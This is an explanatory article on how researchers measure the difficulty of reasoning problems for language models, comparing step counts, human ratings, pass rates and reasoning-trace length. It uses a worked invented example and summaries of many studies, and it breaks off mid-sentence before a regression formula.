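# How hard is a reasoning problem for a language model? Difficulty measures and why none is standard

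## What does it mean to call a reasoning problem hard for a language model?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers test these models on reasoning problems, which are questions in mathematics, logic, science or programming that take several inferences to answer. Some of these problems are easy for a given model and others are hard, and much research depends on telling them apart. A difficulty measure is any rule that gives each problem a number or level to show how hard it is. Three measures in current use are the number of steps in a worked answer, the school grade of the exam the question came from, and how often models get the question wrong. They often rank the same questions in different orders.

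### Why researchers need a measure

A model's average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Suppose two models both solve 90% of easy questions, but one solves 60% of hard questions and the other 30%. On a test with nine easy questions for every hard one, they score 87 and 84. On a test split evenly, they score 75 and 60. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) assign each question a difficulty z between 0 and 1 and write s(z) for a model's expected success at that difficulty. The benchmark score is then the average of s(z) over the questions' difficulties. If part of the range has no questions, a model can improve there without any change in its score. In ten of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth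 of the whole range to cover it evenly. This result depends on difficulties estimated from one selection of models, and another measure would place the questions differently. Curriculum-style evaluation, which tests a model on questions arranged by difficulty and reports how far up it succeeds, also depends on the difficulty measure.

Training makes the need for a measure of difficulty more acute. Developers commonly improve reasoning by letting a model attempt a question several times, checking the answers and reinforcing whatever led to correct ones. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of this kind, the model learns from the contrast between its attempts at the same question. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) explains that there is almost no contrast when all the attempts succeed or all fail. Trainers therefore look at the pass rate,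 the share of a model's attempts at a question that are correct. With G attempts, and r = 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the pass rate is P = (1/G) Σr. Li and colleagues use 1 − P as the difficulty.

*QUBRIC* (2026), which deals with open-ended questions graded against written criteria, keeps only material with pass rates between 20 and 50%. The model soon has nothing left to learn from material above that range, while material below it yields rewards too seldom and is noisier. Having a filter mattered more than its exact limits. Other ranges moved the test results by a few points in either direction, while removing the filter lowered them by 6.8 points on one set of hard prompts. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) uses a cruder rule, discarding problems that weak models always solve and problems that strong models never solve, since the latter may be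 impossible. Curriculum training, which means training a model on questions in a chosen order of difficulty, usually easy first, requires ranking all the questions rather than just filtering them.

Difficulty also matters once a model is in use. A model can write a long or a short reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards its answer, and longer traces take more time and cost more money. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, point out that a fixed token budget can use too many tokens on easy problems and too few on hard ones. They trained a small model to choose between answering at once, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes controllers that choose a search strategy based on estimated difficulty and others that set the length of the trace. These controllers can lower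 the average cost, but only if they have informative estimates of difficulty or uncertainty.

### No agreed definition

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that difficulty is "not a universally agreed-upon metric". They compared five earlier studies of whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones, or the reverse, and checked whether each measured difficulty for people or for language models. Two used difficulty for people, one used difficulty for language models, and two used both. The five studies also reached conflicting conclusions, and Kordi and colleagues suspect that reliance on human judgements of difficulty is one reason.

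In *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey of training data, Wu (2026) reports that no rigorous definition of difficulty is universally accepted. Wu lists four kinds of measure in use for language models: loss (the penalty a model incurs in training for a poor prediction), perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a model), the accuracy of reference models, and length. A formal definition comes from an analysis of generalisation error, but applying it to a language model would take too much computation. Perplexity takes little computation, but Wu cautions that it can also rise because a text comes from an unfamiliar domain.

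People who build tests meet the same problem with single tasks. Ivan Bercovich reviews submissions to Terminal Bench, a benchmark of jobs that an AI agent carries out through a computer's command line. The rules for its third edition tie difficulty to what a human expert finds hard. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) calls this a reasonable starting point, but points out that a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, and can get stuck on an interactive text-screen program that people find straightforward. Bercovich still holds that "there is a true measure of difficulty" and that trials on models are the best available diagnostic, though not the definition.

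### A property of the question, or a relation to a solver

Whether such a true measure exists depends on what difficulty is. On one view, it is a property of the question itself, present even if nobody attempts the question. *4OPS* (2026), a study of integer arithmetic puzzles, defines a puzzle's difficulty as the smallest number of operations needed to solve it, which an exact solver computes. The study found that features of these shortest solutions predict the difficulty class with perfect accuracy. The classes are themselves derived from the shortest solutions, so this confirms that the definition is consistent. *4OPS* does not establish whether people find the same puzzles hard.

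*Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) also proposes measuring difficulty by counting steps of thought. It argues that using a model's loss is circular, because the model's current state determines which examples count as hard, and those examples determine what the model trains on next. It also argues that loss doesn't separate the limits of one model from the complexity of the task.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) defines the difficulty of a task without reference to anyone's results. Difficulty is the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable method for the task, including the steps spent trying and verifying candidates. The definition suits tasks such as addition or sorting, but it is hard to apply to a single question, because any question taken alone has a trivial method, which is to store the answer and print it. Hernández-Orallo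 concludes that an instance has a difficulty only relative to a task with many instances, or to a way of solving it. For example, 30 + 0 is easy as an instance of addition. The problem is also a practical one for language models, because a model may have memorised the answer to a test question during training.

On the other conception, difficulty is a relation between a question and a solver, that is, whoever or whatever attempts it. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) gives a compact version:

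Difficulty(q; S) = Pr[S fails on q | q is valid]

Here q is the question and S the solver. The condition on the right is needed because models also fail on ambiguous or defective questions. A separate checking agent removes these before failures are counted. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) instead measures difficulty by the shortest stretch of reasoning that is enough for a given model to reach the correct answer, so padding after that point does not make a question look harder.

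Difficulty that is relative to the solver changes when the solver changes, and a model changes throughout training. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 school mathematics questions through a single training run and found that the pass rates of individual questions rose and fell substantially. The overall ranking stayed fairly stable, but many questions moved into or out of any particular difficulty band, so a list of "medium" questions made before the run went out of date.

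Psychologists have argued over the same distinction for human solvers. In *Beyond Psychometrics*, Beckmann, Birney and Goode (2017) use "complexity" for the demands that a task and its circumstances impose, and "difficulty" for how well people cope with them. They object that difficulty in this sense explains little, because the only answer to why a question is hard is that few people solved it. That is true, but difficulty can still be used for prediction. A pass rate of 20% is a fair forecast of the next attempt even if nobody knows what caused the failures. A step count does suggest a cause, but it may be the wrong one for a particular solver, who may find twelve routine steps easier than one unfamiliar idea.

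Much empirical work takes a middle position. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) accept that difficulty can be seen as intrinsic, but they measure it as the share of a reference population that answers wrongly. A reference population is the set of models or people whose answers are used to estimate difficulty. Theirs consisted of eight language models.

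### Three families of measure

The difficulty measures in use fall into groups according to where their numbers come from. Measures in the first group are based on the question and its reference solution, which is the worked answer supplied with the question, usually by a person. They use the length of the solution, the number of steps in it, the formal structure of the problem, or scores for the skills and knowledge the problem requires.

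Measures in the second family come from people. A human rating may be an expert's score, a school grade or the level of a competition. A firmer measure is the share of exam candidates who got a question wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) collects a decade of mathematics questions from South Korea's national college entrance exam, with error rates for the whole cohort. An error rate shows how hard a question was for those candidates, and anyone who applies it to a language model assumes that it reflects difficulty for the model too.

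The third family of measures is based on models. It includes their pass rates, loss, confidence, and the length of their reasoning traces, as well as estimates from statistical tools such as the Rasch model, which infers question difficulty and solver ability together. The families are not sharply separated. Kordi and colleagues, for example, count answer length and number of steps among the "human-based" measures.

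### Five questions and two models

An invented example shows how much the families of difficulty measures can differ. Five questions, A to E, have solutions of different lengths. People have rated each question from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest), and two models, M and N, have attempted each one many times.

| Question | Steps | Human rating | Pass rate of M | Pass rate of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 95% | 70% |
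| B | 3 | 5 | 40% | 85% |
| C | 5 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| D | 8 | 3 | 60% | 40% |
| E | 12 | 4 | 80% | 20% |

The usual way to compare two such columns is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how far two measures put the same questions in the same order. Spearman's version replaces each value by its rank, from easiest to hardest, and takes the difference d between a question's two ranks. For n questions without ties,

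ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and values near 0 mean little relation. With five questions, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120.

Questions A to E rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by number of steps and 1, 5, 2, 3, 4 by human rating. The squared differences between these ranks are 0, 9, 1, 1 and 1, which total 12, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.40. For the models, a lower pass rate means a harder question, which gives ranks of 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 for M and 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 for N. The human and M rankings differ by one place on D and one on E, so the squared differences total 2 and ρ = 0.90. Between M and N they total 18, and ρ = 0.10.

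Human ratings are an excellent guide to difficulty for M, but for N they reach only 0.20, while the number of steps reaches 0.60. Someone who tested only M would therefore overestimate how well human ratings predict difficulty for language models in general. Steps and human ratings disagree mostly because of question B, which is short but which people find hardest; the two measures agree perfectly on the other four questions. The choice of model would also matter in training, because a filter that keeps questions with pass rates between 20 and 50% selects only B for M, and only D and E for N.

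### What a good measure must do

A measure should give the same result when repeated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) separates two sources of error: temporary circumstances, such as a tired participant, and peculiarities of the question, such as confusing wording. Pass rates contain the first kind of error because a model's attempts vary by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a question, a pass rate from 8 attempts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and one from 32 attempts has a standard error of about 9. Li and colleagues used 32 attempts and ignored changes below 12.5 points when they counted reversals in a question's difficulty. More attempts don't reduce the error from confusing wording, because the wording is the same each time.

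A repeatable difficulty measure is of little use unless it also predicts which individual problems a model will fail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on a set of American competition problems. That average doesn't provide an informed estimate of the model's chance of solving any particular problem in the set, even if the problem is known to be very easy or very hard.

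A difficulty measure should also track difficulty and nothing else. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies the standards of psychological testing to language models, states the general requirement that results should correlate with tests of similar phenomena, and only with those. Word count is a doubtful measure because it can rank a wordy but easy problem above a hard one.

Finally, a measure should hold for solvers that were not used to make it. M's pass rates predict M's next attempts almost by construction, but they are nearly useless for predicting N's. Kordi and colleagues tested their scores, which came from thousands of models, on a newer model family, Qwen3, and found that accuracy fell steadily from the easier groups of questions to the harder ones. Results from smaller populations are more mixed. Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four and ranked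 the same questions by each group's failures. The two rankings correlated at 0.849 on one set of competition mathematics and only 0.519 on another.

Measures that rely on a single model depend even more on which model is used. *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) scores a problem by how much a model revises its predictions as it processes the text. The scores correlated with known difficulty levels at 0.52 on average with a Llama model of middling ability, at 0.43 with the strongest model and at 0.27 with the weakest. The suggested reason is that a weak model cannot tell the problems apart, while a strong one finds most of them easy. According to Zhou and colleagues, even statistical estimates from many models depend heavily on which models and benchmarks went into them. They instead rate what each question demands, on scales that stay the same whichever models take the test.

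## Are problems with longer solutions or more steps harder?

The number of steps in a solution doesn't depend on which models take the test, so using it to measure difficulty doesn't require choosing a reference population. In *An Analysis of the Structural Variables That Determine Problem-Solving Difficulty*, Loftus (1970) gave sixth-grade pupils 100 arithmetic word problems on a computer that did the calculations, so the pupils only had to choose the operations. Loftus thought it "quite probable" that problems with more words or more steps would be harder. Many researchers now assume the same of language models, and a short calculation supports this assumption.

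### The case for counting steps

Suppose that a solution takes n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake spoils the answer. If the steps succeed or fail independently of one another, their probabilities multiply:

P(correct) = pⁿ

With p = 0.98, a 10-step solution succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step solution only 36%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H at which success falls to a chosen level s:

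H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, a step accuracy of 98% gives about 34 steps and one of 99% gives about 69, so halving the error rate doubles the length of problem the model can solve. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes a more general version, in which the logarithm of accuracy falls in proportion to a question's complexity. If complexity is the number of steps, this reduces to pⁿ.

*Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* goes furthest and makes the step count the definition of difficulty, under the name "depth of thought" (DoT). A strong "teacher" model solves each question in numbered steps, and a simple program counts them. For a question x whose reasoning trace c has k steps,

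DoT(x) = k

A second version divides k by log(1 + the number of tokens in c) to offset wordiness. The correction is mild. Lengthening a six-step trace from 200 to 600 tokens lowers its score only from 1.13 to 0.94. The questions are then grouped by number of steps, such as 1–3, 4–6 and 7 or more, and a smaller model trains on the groups with the fewest steps first.

The argument for this definition is that people who call a problem difficult mainly mean that it takes more intermediate conclusions. A count is also easy to inspect, since anyone can read the steps and see why a question was placed in its band. Under this proposal, background knowledge and difficult language also matter, but they are secondary.

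One objection is that a teacher model may write a long chain for a simple task. The proposal's answer is that a proper chain contains only the minimal steps necessary. This changes the definition, because the teacher's count becomes an estimate of the minimum, and that estimate needs to be validated. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) uses a similar measure and calls it a model's estimate. The proposal predicts that depth will correlate with conventional difficulty levels, that training in order of depth will work better than training in order of length or of a model's ratings, and that the measure will remain consistent across different teachers. It is a position paper and reports no experiments testing these predictions.

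### Unequal and dependent steps

The pⁿ formula gives every step the same chance of success. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, tested it on five models, none of them specialised reasoning models. They used three kinds of generated task, each requiring between 5 and 50 updates: following transformations of a 3 × 3 grid, tracking seven changing variables, and working out alliances and rivalries among ten agents. At five steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58% of the grid tasks, 98% of the variable tasks and 35% of the alliance tasks. One likely reason for the low alliance score is that a single new alliance can change many other relationships, so one step in that task requires many inferences.

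In the grid and variable tasks, pⁿ fit the decline in accuracy well, accounting for over 90% of the variation. It fit the alliance task less well. Claude's fitted p there was 0.863, which predicts 23% success at ten steps, but Claude's actual success rate was 5%.

Steps within one solution can also differ in how likely they are to succeed. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that reliability over a long text depends on a few key decisions, and they replace the single error rate with two, one for key tokens and one for the rest. The same algebra applies to steps. Suppose a 50-step solution has three key steps that each succeed 80% of the time and 47 routine steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time. The whole solution then succeeds 49% of the time. Adding 50 routine steps lowers this to 46%, while adding one key step instead lowers it to 39%. The 51-step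 solution is therefore harder than the 100-step one, although a plain count would rank it as much easier.

The independence assumption also fails, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show this effect.

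*R-Horizon* (2025) found a similar shortfall with whole problems. It linked competition questions so that the answer to one supplied a number needed in the next, and counted a chain as correct only if every answer was right. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of the single questions from one competition but only 24.6% of the chains of five. If each answer independently had an 87.3% chance of being right, about 51% of the chains would be correct. The reason for the gap may be that long chains need additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values, which is why *h1* (2025) calls the independence formula "overly optimistic".

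Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found the opposite when AI agents carried out chains of jobs through web services. Chains of 20 jobs succeeded 33 percentage points more often than expected from multiplying the success rates for the separate jobs. This may be partly because agents could evidently skip some of the 20 jobs. The grader checked only the final result and the earlier results on which that result depended, and successful runs had a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per job.

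A model can also correct a mistake before giving its answer. If it immediately catches half of its errors, 98% accuracy per step has the same effect as 99%, and success on 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats a run as clean, contaminated by an error that can still be repaired, or beyond repair. In the paper's model, survival over a long run depends mainly on the rate of recovery, and a step count doesn't measure how easy the errors are to notice.

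### One problem, two counts

Even if steps were equal and independent, someone would have to decide which steps to count. For example, one way to find the number of matches in a 64-player knockout tournament is to add up the matches in each of the six rounds, which gives 63. Another is to subtract one from 64, because each match eliminates one player and only the champion remains.

One way to count the matches in a 64-player knockout tournament is to add them up round by round. The first round has 32 matches, and later rounds have 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 63. This takes six halvings and five additions, or 11 operations. The other way uses the observation that every match knocks out exactly one player. Everyone except the champion must lose once, so there are 64 − 1 = 63 matches. This takes two steps, the observation and the subtraction.

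With p = 0.98, the formula gives 80% for the round-by-round solution and 96% for the short one. If the tournament grows to 1,024 players, the long solution grows to 19 operations while the short one stays at two. The question's step count therefore depends on which solution is chosen, and for most benchmarks whoever wrote the reference solution makes that choice. Using the minimum would set the count at two, but that is accurate only for a solver that notices the shortcut.

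The count also depends on what qualifies as a step. *Not All Queries Need Deep Thought* (2026) tells a model to count each fact extracted from the question, each calculation and each deduction. By that rule, the long solution has 12 steps, including reading the number 64 from the question, and the short solution has four. Someone who counts each line as a step could write the long solution on one line, as 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63, making it the shorter of the two.

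*TRACES* (2026) lists four ways to divide a model's reasoning trace into steps: splitting at tokens or sentences, splitting at paragraphs, having the model insert markers as it writes, and asking a model to divide the text. It found no consensus on what a step is. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the same 100 traces averaged 111.7 units when split by paragraph and 182.3 when split by sentence. The choice of method could also change how questions rank, since there is little reason to expect every count to rise by the same factor. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that blank lines, which mark paragraph breaks, can fall in the middle of a derivation or a piece of code, and that some models use fewer of them. When a language model does the splitting, the result can vary between attempts.

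Many steps in a trace may not matter. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted steps one at a time and found that over 90% of these deletions left the answer unchanged. The number of steps in a trace is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum needed. The result doesn't show that 90% of the steps could be deleted together, because two steps may each make the other redundant.

The length of the tournament's short solution also doesn't measure how hard it is to think of. Loftus describes a classic experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two strings that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The solution is to tie a pair of pliers to one string, swing it like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other. This takes only a few actions, but people are slow to think of using a tool as a weight.

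The pⁿ formula covers carrying out a plan but not finding one. If a solver finds the plan with probability f, its chance of success is f × pⁿ. With p = 0.98, a two-step solution that the solver thinks of one time in ten succeeds about 10% of the time, well below the 36% for 50 obvious steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) studies a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles used as test material. It notes that solving them often depends more on one correct simplification than on a long derivation without errors. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) separates conceptual complexity from length when it compares correct solutions to the same problem. Its instructions for judging conceptual complexity are to ignore the number of steps unless it reflects different ideas.

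### Questions from one template

Many of these difficulties disappear when a program generates all the questions from one template. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) built 2,400 logic problems that ask whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. Only one rule leads to each conclusion, so each proof has a single route and its depth is known exactly. Accuracy fell with depth for all eight models. GPT-5.5, the most accurate, fell to 67% at depth 20. Beyond depth 10, most of the others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

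Questions that needed deeper proofs were also longer, and depth and length correlated at 0.97. A first regression attributed almost the whole decline to length, but it could not reliably separate two variables that were so closely correlated. The researchers therefore wrote new problems in which questions of different depths shared the same list of facts and rules. With the length fixed at about 2,600 tokens, the average accuracy of four models still fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. Length had a comparable effect, since the same models' accuracy on depth-0 questions was 99% with a short list and 86% with the long one.

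In a family like this, the step count can rank questions correctly by difficulty even where pⁿ is wrong about how accuracy declines. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) generated arithmetic word problems with increasing numbers of operations. Under pⁿ, accuracy would fall most over the first few added steps. Most models' accuracy instead stayed near 100% for a while and then dropped sharply, which would be expected if steps became less reliable as the chain grew. Most models also did worse on problems that the generator had reversed, so even a single generator can produce more than one scale of difficulty. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) isolates another hidden variable, the number of digits, by varying it separately from the number of operations.

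However, the difficulty of a given count depends on the model and its training. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) was trained on one family of logic problems and then solved 40% of problems from that family at depth 28. Of six much stronger general models without that training, only one, with 397 billion parameters, matched it.

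### Mixed collections

The relation is much weaker in most benchmarks, which mix topics and methods. In *Too long; didn't solve*, Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) examined 607 new competition-style mathematics problems from researchers and olympiad medallists. Each had a whole-number answer and required at least three reasoning steps. The writers rejected or revised any problem that the screening models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking, could solve. Five other models then made five attempts at each problem, and their failure rates ranged from 42% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-4.1.

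The study measured length in words. The average failure rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.28 with question length and 0.32 with the length of the reference solution. Both correlations are small but clearly different from zero. Solution length accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the difficulty ranking (0.32 squared is 0.10). The screening removed easier problems, which may have lowered both figures through range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a sample covers only a narrow band of difficulty.

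Cabrera and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates one overall trend while giving each model its own baseline and sensitivity to length. The failure rate rose by 0.118 per unit of log(1 + words) for question length and by 0.137 for solution length. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the question's length is associated with a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher, compared with about 9 for doubling the solution's length. Failure rates vary far more than this around the trends, with a standard deviation of about 34 points, although some of that variation comes from having only five attempts per model.

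The effect of length therefore remains after controlling for which model was tested, the study's only control. The regressions did not control for topic or level (high school, undergraduate or graduate), and each included either question length or solution length, but not both. Models may fail more often on longer questions because of the length itself, or because harder topics take more words to state. Solution length is even harder to interpret, since it also depends on how much detail the writer included.

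GPT-5's results suggest that step counts are a poor way to compare difficulty across different kinds of problem. In a version of the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that the model could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. Yet it failed 42% of its attempts at a set of problems where the minimum for inclusion was three steps. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that benchmark reports consider adjusting results for length or breaking them down by length. This treats length as something that can distort comparisons between models, and their evidence supports that use better than it supports ranking problems by length.

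## Does the length of a model's own reasoning show how hard a problem is?

Another common difficulty measure is the length of the model's own reasoning trace. Measuring it takes little extra computation, because the model writes the trace anyway and a program only has to count the tokens or steps. It needs no answer key, so researchers can apply it to questions that have no agreed answer. It can also distinguish between questions that a model always gets right, which all have a pass rate of 100%.

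Raw reasoning lengths can't be compared across models. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave six reasoning models the same 100 programming tasks and told them to number their steps. The average ranged from 5.0 steps per task for Qwen-QwQ to 8.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Eight steps is about average for Gemini but long for Qwen-QwQ, so length can at most rank problems for a single model.

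### The match with human response times

In November 2025, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT published the strongest evidence for trace length as a measure of difficulty in the PNAS paper *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems and compared their effort. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends on its hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

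The problems came from seven tasks. Two were arithmetic, one in figures and one in words. The others were syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (for example, working out who is tallest from a few comparisons), intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and other models with published weights gave consistent results.

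Within a task, the questions that took people longer also drew longer traces from the model. The correlation averaged 0.57, according to the summary in Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), and ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on the task. Across tasks it was 0.97, with arithmetic the least demanding for both people and models and ARC the most. (These are Pearson correlations, which compare the values themselves rather than their ranks.)

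The within-task figure matters more for sorting the questions in one benchmark. Its correlation of 0.57 corresponds to about a third of the variation in response times. The across-task figure comes from only seven tasks, which differ widely in how long they take, and averaging over many questions removes much of the noise in individual ones.

Human response time is also different from a model's risk of failure. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reports that every reasoning model in the released data solved every arithmetic question. So longer traces on those questions did not go with more errors, although they may still have reflected more work.

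Hu and Wang found good evidence that models write longer reasoning traces for harder arithmetic questions. They ran two OpenAI models with published weights, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on the arithmetic questions and compared easier kinds with harder ones: addition versus subtraction, sums without carrying versus sums with it, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. The harder kind had longer traces on average in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying is the most informative case because it adds work without making the question longer. It reliably slowed people when the sums were written in figures but not when they were written in words, and the larger model's trace lengths showed the same pattern.

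### Single questions and groups of questions

The match is much looser for single questions than for groups. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The task has no correct answers, but Davidson varied its difficulty by changing the offensive terms in the posts. The choice is easy when only one post contains a racist slur, but when both contain the same kind of term, the reader has to weigh other details. People took 31% longer on these harder pairs, and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer.

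For single decisions, however, trace length and response time correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions within each of 28 combinations of terms, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Part of the gap is due to noise in the human response times, since each came from one person and includes reading speed, attention and the time taken to click. Even so, these figures support trace length as a measure of difficulty for kinds of question much more than for individual questions.

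The match between trace length and human effort also depends on the model. *m2sv* (2026), a test in which models relate maps to street-level photographs, sorted its questions by how long people took over them. Gemini 3 Pro's traces grew steadily from the easy group to the hard one. Two small Qwen models given extra training for the task wrote traces of nearly constant length across the groups, despite higher accuracy. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people's response times with models' token counts on 50 items made from invented words. o4-mini tended to write more on the items that took people more effort, but the results did not support a general correspondence.

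Trace length can rank an easier task as the harder one. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to compute a sum and then square it. The compound task was harder both because it required more operations and because the model's accuracy on it was 12.5% lower.

### A model trained only on mazes

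A model might write more on some problems because they need more computation, or because similar problems in its training data came with long solutions. A large model's training data is too vast to check, so Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, built a small model whose training they controlled completely.

The researchers used mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. A standard search algorithm called A* finds the shortest route through such a maze by repeatedly exploring the square with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining. The number of operations A* performs measures exactly how much work it needs to solve the maze. The researchers generated 500,000 mazes, all with Wilson's algorithm, ran A* on each, and wrote out every operation as text. They then trained a model with about 380 million parameters to produce this text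 followed by the route. The parameters started at random values, so the model learned only from these mazes.

On 1,000 new mazes of the same type, the model found a valid route 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer where A* needed more operations. On 100 grids with no walls, it found a valid route for only five. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without finding a solution. On mazes from a generator that produces quite different layouts, the relation between trace length and A* operations disappeared.

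Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem lies from the training data rather than how much computation it needs. Their experiment separates the two well because the complexity of each maze is known exactly, and neither human ratings nor hidden exposure to similar problems can confound the comparison. It also shows that imitation is enough to make trace length follow complexity on familiar problems, so a correlation on a familiar benchmark does not prove that the model adjusts its computation to the difficulty of new problems.

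But the empty grids were easy only for A*. They were very hard for this model, which failed 95 times out of 100. If difficulty depends on both the question and the solver, the long traces correctly indicated difficulty and were misleading only about how complex the mazes were.

The result from the maze model could be weaker for large reasoning models. Their training covers far more varied problems, so fewer problems are wholly unfamiliar to them. Developers also train many of them, including DeepSeek-R1, with rewards for correct answers, whereas the maze model only imitated finished searches. This difference seems to matter. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which smaller models learned to imitate the traces of models trained with rewards. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for the original models and 0.34 for their imitators.

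The relation between trace length and difficulty may therefore not break down as completely in large models as it did in the mazes, but good results on familiar tasks don't rule out a similar effect. If a benchmark mixes familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question, ranking the questions by trace length may partly rank them by unfamiliarity. Wu pointed out the same weakness in perplexity.

### Changing the effort setting

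Three groups of critics replied to the MIT study in PNAS. One objection was that two systems can behave alike but work quite differently. This objection matters much less for measuring difficulty than for claims about human thinking, because trace length could rank questions correctly even if the model's reasoning did not resemble human reasoning at all.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues argue in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026) that trace length may reflect learned habits of wordiness rather than effort that the model adjusts to each problem. They varied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning-effort setting between low, medium and high, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for trivial questions such as 2 + 2.

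Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting changes the match with human response times. They ran both GPT-OSS models at all three effort levels on six of the seven MIT tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles. Correlations within individual tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, depending on the task and the model, but barely changed with the effort setting. The correlation across tasks was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high.

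The stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the effort setting hardly changed the traces. On arithmetic, traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. They interpret the result as evidence that the setting only imposes an upper limit, while training determines how much of that allowance each question uses. This is plausible for the two models, but the experiment was not a strong test of whether the correlation holds when trace length changes. Their statistical tests for an effect of the setting were also inconclusive.

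With these models, the choice of effort level should make little difference to how arithmetic questions rank in difficulty. It is still unknown whether a ranking would stay the same under a change that doubled or halved the length of the traces.

### Failed attempts and successful ones

A long trace can come from a hard question or from an attempt that is going badly. Wang separates the two by distinguishing "difficulty registration" from "deliberation allocation". A solver registers difficulty if it spends longer on harder questions. Allocation is how it distributes further work after it runs into difficulty, including whether it persists or gives up.

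Wang reanalysed data that the MIT group had released on three tasks: ARC puzzles, intuitive reasoning, and a relational reasoning task called Cortes. The ARC data cover 400 puzzles, with 4,091 human attempts. Puzzles that took people longer did tend to draw longer traces, but the rank correlations for five reasoning models were only 0.16 to 0.30. The analysis then holds the question fixed with a regression of this form:

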